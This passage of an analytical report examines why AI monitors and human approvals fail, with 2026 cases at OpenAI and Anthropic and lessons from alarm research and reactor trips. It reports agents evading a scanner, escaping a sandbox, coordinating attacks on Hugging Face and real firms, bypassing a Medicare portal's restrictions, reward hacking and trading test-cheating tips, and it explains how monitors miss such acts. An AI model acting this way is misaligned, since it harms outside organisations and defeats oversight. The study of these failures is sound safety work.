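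Many users go further and remove the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow every command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

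Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these approvals while it is running.

Users may also remove prompts for reasons other than fatigue, such as running a session on a disposable machine where little can go wrong. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Even so, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers not to treat repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learned permission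 rules from a tired user's clicks would keep allowing actions the user had approved without paying attention.

### What happens to the miss rate when users remove a monitor

A monitor catches nothing while it is off. If m is its miss rate while running, and s is the share of harmful actions that occur while it is off, its effective miss rate is

s + (1 − s) × m.

Auto mode has a published miss rate of 17%. If a quarter of harmful actions occur while the monitor is off, the effective miss rate rises to about 38%. The increase is smaller for manual prompts. If users miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, switching the prompts off for a quarter of those commands raises the miss rate to about 90%.

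This affects which threshold to choose. The stricter setting in the earlier worked example missed 6.6% of harmful actions, but it stopped about 21 times as many harmless ones as the laxer setting. If everybody keeps the laxer monitor on, the stricter one catches fewer harmful actions overall once more than about 11% of them occur while annoyed users have it switched off. Nobody has published how many users switch the monitor off at either setting, so a developer can't yet tell whether it has passed that point.

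The share of harmful actions may also differ from the share of sessions. It would be lower if people mostly remove prompts on disposable machines, and higher if they remove them for risky work. Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that it is higher. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

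*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The 80 cases don't prove that automatic approval raised the risk, because we don't know how many people used it without losing files.

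### Matching responses to an alarm's record

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms based on those in aircraft cockpits. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

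Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, that person would answer 25 at random and so ignore about 19 of the true ones. Suppose answering a false alarm does one unit of harm and ignoring a true one does ten. By the earlier formula, any alarm with more than a 9.1% chance of being true deserves an answer, so the person should answer all 100. That would do 75 units of harm, compared with about 206 for matching.

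People can do better if the alarm comes with evidence, and a permission prompt at least shows the command. But a monitor's precision can be far below the range that Bliss and colleagues tested. It was 2% in the earlier worked example, and a person who matched that rate would act on only one stop in 50.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, acting on an alarm, from reliance, taking no precautions while there is no alarm. The user of a halting monitor complies by accepting a stop instead of overriding it, and relies on the monitor by leaving the agent to work unwatched.

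In Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance depends only on precision, and their reliance only on how often silence is correct. A rational user of the laxer monitor in the worked example would therefore doubt its stops but still trust its silence. It was rarely right when it stopped an action, but more than 99.99% of the actions it allowed were harmless, mainly because nearly all actions are.

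Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, and judging this took some mental arithmetic. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group worked without help. The other three had an automatic alarm, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. The last column of the table gives d′, which measures how well people tell failures from normal readings. A d′ of zero means guessing.

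| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Failures without an alarm | Average response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm system | None | None | All | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The students with false alarms did worse than those with no alarm system, even though their system caught every failure. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect system, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses had no such effect on compliance, and students in the miss-prone group responded to the few alarms they heard in 0.37 seconds.

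False alarms also reduced reliance. The students who got false alarms did worse at the joystick task than the group with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their system never missed a failure, and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect, so they had no reason to keep checking. If the same happens with AI agents, over-blocking will make users watch the agent more closely between stops and lose some of the time the monitor was meant to save.

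These groups had only about eight students each. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might do more harm simply because people notice them more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this by telling participants after every trial whether they had been right. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and before each image a red or green signal told them whether to expect it. When 95% of the red signals were correct, students also trusted the green ones. When only 75% of the red signals were correct, students gave the green ones no weight, although the green signals were 90% accurate in both groups. The accuracy of the green signals didn't affect compliance with the red ones.

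The students received feedback on both kinds of error, so a difference in how noticeable the errors are can't be the whole explanation. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop trusting it when it raises no alarm. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), found the same pattern in response times but not in the students' estimates of their confidence. Asking users whether they trust a monitor may therefore not show how false alarms have changed their behaviour.

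Students in all four groups would have done better by following the signals alone than they did by combining them with their own judgment. This is an argument for letting an accurate monitor stop actions by itself. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants made the opposite mistake and kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

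### Whether fewer false alarms improve responses

The students who received more accurate red signals were randomly assigned, so their trust in the green signals is good evidence that reducing false alarms can restore reliance. An experiment with AI agents had less encouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

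One group approved or refused all 18 actions, and blocked 59.6% of the seven that deserved a refusal. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through, and participants reviewed only the other ten. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but the group blocked only 53.9% of the seven. Its participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but didn't make better decisions. They may have had no chance to learn that a prompt was now more likely to deserve a refusal, since the session took about 11 minutes.

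A third group set a rule in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went too far. Even with fewer interruptions, they approved 67% of these actions when asked, compared with 40% in the first group.

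Yan's participants still blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Bad actions were common in Yan's simulation, the prompts were in plain language, and nobody had to answer more than 18 of them. The comparison also depends on how actions were labeled. In the first group, 88% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach although many people would welcome it. The simulation was also scripted and run by a single researcher, and the third group included people recruited later than the others.

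The timing of prompts may matter as well as their number. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents operate websites that contained manipulative designs. They tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought, but almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. A monitor that prompts people only at such moments might keep their attention, although these participants didn't face hundreds of prompts a day.

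### Air traffic controllers and doctors

Professionals don't always respond to false alarms as students do. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

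That last finding probably explains much of the difference. Controllers can judge the danger from radar without the alert, whereas Dixon and colleagues deliberately made their gauge hard to read. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers relied more on the system, and complied with it less, when a conflict was difficult to visualise. False alarms may therefore do the most harm when people can't easily check them.

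Users of AI agents are often in that position, for example when a prompt shows only the name of a script. Even people who investigate may look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many.

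The controllers' alerts were also much more likely to be true than many monitors' stops. Even at the worst centre, 42% were true. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. We can't assume that controllers there would respond as the American controllers did. The American results also come from records of only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and training as well as in how often their alerts were false.

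A correct alert can also be useless if it sounds after an air traffic controller has dealt with the problem. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at high altitude were nuisances. They based this on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. Similarly, a monitor adds nothing by asking a user to confirm something the user has just requested.

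Wickens and colleagues accept that false alarms make people in health care ignore true ones. However, the share of prescribing alerts that doctors override is a poor measure of this effect. One doctor may override an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Another may accept an alert but would have chosen a different drug anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a better method from research on how doctors respond to clinical reminders, which is to compare decisions made with alerts to similar decisions made without them. Developers of AI agents would need the same comparison to learn whether their monitors' stops change what users do, since an override can mean that the user is tired or that the stop was wrong.

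### From answering alarms to reporting failures

These experiments measured how people respond to an alarm or supervise a system, but not whether they would admit a failure afterwards, and the two may be only loosely related. A user who clicked "approve" on a harmful command shares the blame for it, so they may have more reason to keep quiet than a user whose monitor let the command through without a prompt. Many users would also have few records to draw on for a report, because only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

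Hearing about other people's failures also doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In the same survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though other differences between the groups could explain it.

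Researchers could extend Anthropic's design to study reporting. After a tester approves the dangerous command, the software could show the simulated damage and ask for an account of what happened. For a random half of the testers, an honest account would end the paid session. If the reporting inequality applies to people as well as companies, fewer testers in that half than in the other should admit that they approved the command.

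## Cases from 2026 of alerts, halts and disclosures at AI developers

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide several times whether to stop a system and whom to tell about its failures. Four cases are documented well enough to follow those decisions: OpenAI's long-running model, a break-in at the company Hugging Face, attacks by Anthropic's models on outside organisations, and a breach of an Australian government website. In the last three, the agents ran in tests without the safeguards that customers' agents have. Most of the record comes from the two companies, so outsiders depend on them to report their own mistakes.

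### A pause, a new monitor and a restart

The long-running model that split an authentication token to get past a scanner also broke out of its sandbox. OpenAI describes a session in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, so neither closing it nor pausing the model could make the method secret again. Six later record-setting entries cite the post.

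OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with revealing such problems. It doesn't explain what first raised the alarm, who ordered the pause or how long the model had been running before the pause. It published its account on 20 July, several weeks after the model returned to internal use. Outsiders therefore learned of the failures, the pause and the restart at the same time, too late to question the restart before it happened.

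Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the trajectory monitor and other new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and it rated all the misses as low severity. The model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a session is repeated, so part of the difference could be chance. The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the misses was the command to kill every process, which failed only because it timed out. In another, the model connected to machines it had no good reason to enter and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

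OpenAI claims that later tuning did not weaken the monitor. It could test this by replaying the same sessions with the tuned version and publishing both results. It could also publish how often users resume a session after the monitor pauses it. Users usually want the work finished, so even a correct pause may achieve little if they respond to it the way Anthropic's testers responded to permission prompts.

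### An alert that led to no stop

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The first warning had come in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

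On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The monitor correctly flagged the activity, and staff confirmed that it was real but judged it tolerable. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the alert may have looked less serious because signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. The monitor could only notify people, so it could not stop the evaluation after they decided to let it run.

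A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, removed the credentials the agents had used and blocked some of the weaknesses. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

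Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's requirements for restarting mattered as much as the decision to stop. If OpenAI had restarted after similarly incomplete repairs, the agents might have found another way out, as they did in July. A longer stop might have given somebody time to connect the message board with the internet access.

The main intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

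OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets (such as passwords and keys) and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

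OpenAI stopped the evaluation faster than it stopped the model that had driven the attack. It reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and it stopped the model's training and use on 25 July. On 29 July, however, it found another version from the family still running. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of work, and it plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

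### Making a stop the default

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, as the June decision shows, an evaluation could continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

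The rule would also have required a pause on 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But responders could still have undermined the rule by calling expected hacking in a hacking test a "false positive". To prevent this, OpenAI would need to define a false positive by whether the action is within the scope of the test. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

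We should be careful about judging the on-call staff by this one decision, which is public because a break-in followed. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff investigated and rightly let pass. If one alert in 500 leads to a break-in that a stop would have prevented, stopping for every alert is worthwhile only if a break-in does more harm than 499 needless stops. The case against the June decision is that what the staff had already found made this alert much more worrying than an average one.

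Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes wrongly dismissed warnings, though it gives no count. Reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise.

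### Records that nobody had read

No alert sounded at Anthropic, which began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all such tests that day, when it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments, and tried to contact the three organisations Claude had attacked. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

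Anthropic stopped its tests before it knew exactly what had happened, whereas OpenAI's staff let theirs continue in June after confirming the activity. But Anthropic stopped far too late for the organisations affected, because the earliest of the three incidents dated from April.

In each test, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's systems but attacked real ones. In one incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

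Anthropic's monitoring caused neither of the two stops. PyPI's automated security system removed the package after about an hour. The research model ended its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic later reran the session from various points, the model usually continued. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a real-time monitor would have had time to intervene. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

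Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic in August and found its answers insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) pointed out that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits.

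The criticism is largely fair. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is true in that no victim had complained, but the company already had the evidence and had no plan to read all of it. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review could have revealed the problem earlier. In the terms of Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, Anthropic had not investigated until a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to. This also supports public disclosure, because one company's report led another to find failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI later disclosed that a setup error at Irregular had given its models internet access too.

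Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. There were at least four. In August, while preparing material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a set of records that the first search had missed. They included a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

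The search found all four known cases, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if these were a random sample of such incidents, a search that detects only about half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of failure might be harder to find.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude wrote that it believed its surroundings were simulated. After the longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. It attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. An authority that wants early reports should therefore expect some of them to be wrong and let companies correct them.

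### Monitors tested in hindsight

Both companies have since checked whether monitors they now use would have caught the incidents. In preliminary experiments on some of the Hugging Face sessions, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is evidence that Auto-review can recognise such actions in long, unfamiliar sessions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions it tested or how many permissible actions Auto-review also flagged.

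The missing false positive rate matters because the purpose of a hacking test is to attack a target. OpenAI notes that the classifiers in its products, which block dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. With the classifiers on, legitimate test actions would have been stopped too, and OpenAI could not have measured the model's abilities. A monitor for such tests has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else.

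A monitor that catches "most" dangerous actions may also be inadequate when many agents work together. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Suppose that 20 agents each attempt the same forbidden step once and a monitor independently misses 10% of attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is about 88%, and the successful agent can then tell the others how. But the monitor would almost certainly catch several of the 20 attempts. Stopping the whole evaluation after the first few alerts could therefore prevent much more harm than blocking each detected action and letting the agents continue.

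OpenAI also has monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These monitors did not run on the ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate is limited evidence of how well the monitors would catch a new one. A page also helps only if people act on it, and the June alert, two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

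Anthropic's new real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking classifiers that come with its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package because Claude had convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier, although that classifier also missed a case.

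Anthropic uses a real-time monitor in its internal tests. If a model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false positive usually wastes only one test run, which Anthropic can repeat, so the threshold for halting can be low. Anthropic had to modify the monitor for training so that models would not learn to evade it.

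### Pauses in training

The companies also halted parts of their model development in 2026, and most of these halts did not begin with a monitor's alarm. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its own safety policy obliged it to.

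On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in training described earlier. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had shown how urgent its new safeguards were, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted other paused work in stages and gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure environments. OpenAI describes the delays as very costly and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. That recurring expense gives a company a reason to monitor less, even if its monitors never halt work by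 mistake.

The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with its hacking tests. Given those dates, the training pause was probably under way or just over when Anthropic stated its earlier position. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic had stopped only some environments, but a reader of the first would not have guessed that Anthropic had paused any training.

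Anthropic had made two other stops before the summer. In February, it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a saved copy of the model and discarded three days of training. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Saved copies give training a safe state because a developer can return to one and lose only the work done since, but this doesn't undo anything the model has done outside the training system.

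### The Australian Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website in June, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site, which publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the site rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. It reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

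Neither side noticed the breach at the time. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found it in a review of past activity that began after the Hugging Face incident. In November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for security tips from the public.

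Staff at Services Australia read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI learned how to break into it, and someone with worse intentions could have used the same weakness. The prime minister's office heard of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it the following week.

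Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and used an unacceptable channel. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

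On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of them as soon as possible. Security is a good reason to keep a weakness out of the news until it is fixed, but not to delay telling the website's owner, who has to fix it.

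The government had its own interest in the timing of disclosure. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff wanted to know whether the company was about to publish. An agency whose website let an intruder in may also be harmed by publicity, so if an operator reports a failure only to the organisation it harmed, both may prefer that the public doesn't hear of it.

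### Who would have found out anyway

The table compares how long discovery and disclosure took. It leaves out OpenAI's long-running model, for which the company gave too few dates.

| Case | From the breach to the company's discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three incidents found in July | About three months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
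| Anthropic, incident found later | About seven months | Not published | Not published |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | About six weeks, by the government |

As the reporting inequality predicts, OpenAI quickly told Hugging Face about a failure that others were about to trace to OpenAI, but was slow to report the Medicare portal failure, which nobody else had noticed. Discovery was almost certain when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, so that disclosure is weak evidence of the company's candour. Its decision to report the Medicare portal failure is better evidence, despite the delay, because discovery was unlikely.

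Other explanations are possible. Hugging Face faced an urgent threat from stolen credentials, while the Medicare breach was long over and seemed minor. OpenAI's review also found many incidents at once, and its staff had to check each one. Within three days, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, although they had noticed nothing, which fits the prediction less well. But OpenAI's announcement had just drawn attention to the whole industry, which may have made Anthropic think discovery was more likely. Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

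OpenAI's disclosure brought demands as well as bad publicity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for computing resources worth $100 million and full details of the attack. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) described demands from other AI executives for more information. Companies watching this could have concluded either that any admission leads to more demands or that vague admissions do.

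### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 records of agents' sessions. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, with more data, after they raised questions and noted gaps. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

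Their work helps outsiders check what the agents did. For example, they concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. The accounts of the late-May warning, the decision on 27 June and the delay on 19 July therefore come only from OpenAI. These admissions are probably true, since they embarrass the company, but nobody independent has checked whether they are complete.

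OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Reviewers who depend on invitations also have a reason to hold back, though a weaker one than the operator has. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

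As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR could therefore look for warnings that staff saw and dismissed, which would answer one of Casar's questions.

Neither investigation can show how many failures companies do not disclose. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a wiki site and used it to trade tips on cheating in tests. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but the public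 has detailed accounts of only a few of those incidents.

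## Enforced halting in reactors, railways, factories, clinics and markets

Other industries forced machines and people to stop long before anyone built a monitor for AI agents. Their records show how often the stops happened, who could cancel them and what people did to avoid them. AI developers have so far published only fragments of this kind of information.

### How a reactor trips

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor by an automatic system or an operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, describes how high pressure in the cooling system triggers one. Four channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and power supply, measure the pressure. If a channel reads above 2,385 pounds per square inch, it switches off a signal that is normally on, which counts as a vote to trip. When two of the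 four channels have voted to trip, the logic cuts power to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. The breaker opens, the equipment holding up the control rods loses power, and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

The design uses different voting rules for deciding on a shutdown and for carrying it out. Two channels must agree before a trip, so one faulty sensor can't shut the reactor down. Two separate sets of logic count the votes, each with its own breaker. Either breaker can drop all the rods, so the reactor can still shut down if a part in one set sticks.

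A channel that loses power counts as a vote to trip, so the system defaults toward shutdown. Testing also makes a false trip more likely, because a technician sets a channel to "trip" before testing it. Until the test ends, any one of the other three channels can shut down the reactor.

An AI operator could copy this voting arrangement but would not have the kind of measurements it depends on. A pressure of 2,400 pounds per square inch is too high whatever the staff intended, but whether an agent may delete a branch depends on what the user meant. If the request is vague, four classifiers that use it as input may all misclassify the action.

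### Restarting after a trip

In February 1983, both reactor trip breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open when the automatic system signalled a trip. The operators recognised the need for a shutdown and carried it out by hand, according to the NRC. The two breakers were meant to back each other up, but they shared a weakness. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told plants with such breakers to make a second device trip them automatically.

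The same letter required plants to make sure they fully understood the cause of an unplanned shutdown, and how their safety equipment had responded, before restarting. At Salem, according to the NRC, the senior shift supervisor had to file a report on the shutdown before requesting permission to restart. The plant's own management gave that permission under a procedure that the regulator had reviewed. OpenAI had no comparable rule in July 2026, when it resumed its hacking evaluations after incomplete repairs.

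A tripped reactor is not yet in a safe state, because radioactive decay keeps heating the core and pumps have to carry that heat away. The NRC has kept a separate count of scrams in which a plant also loses its normal means of removing heat, because these carry more risk. A false trip therefore creates a safety risk as well as a loss of electricity, since the plant has to rely on cooling equipment that might fail.

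### Why scrams became rare

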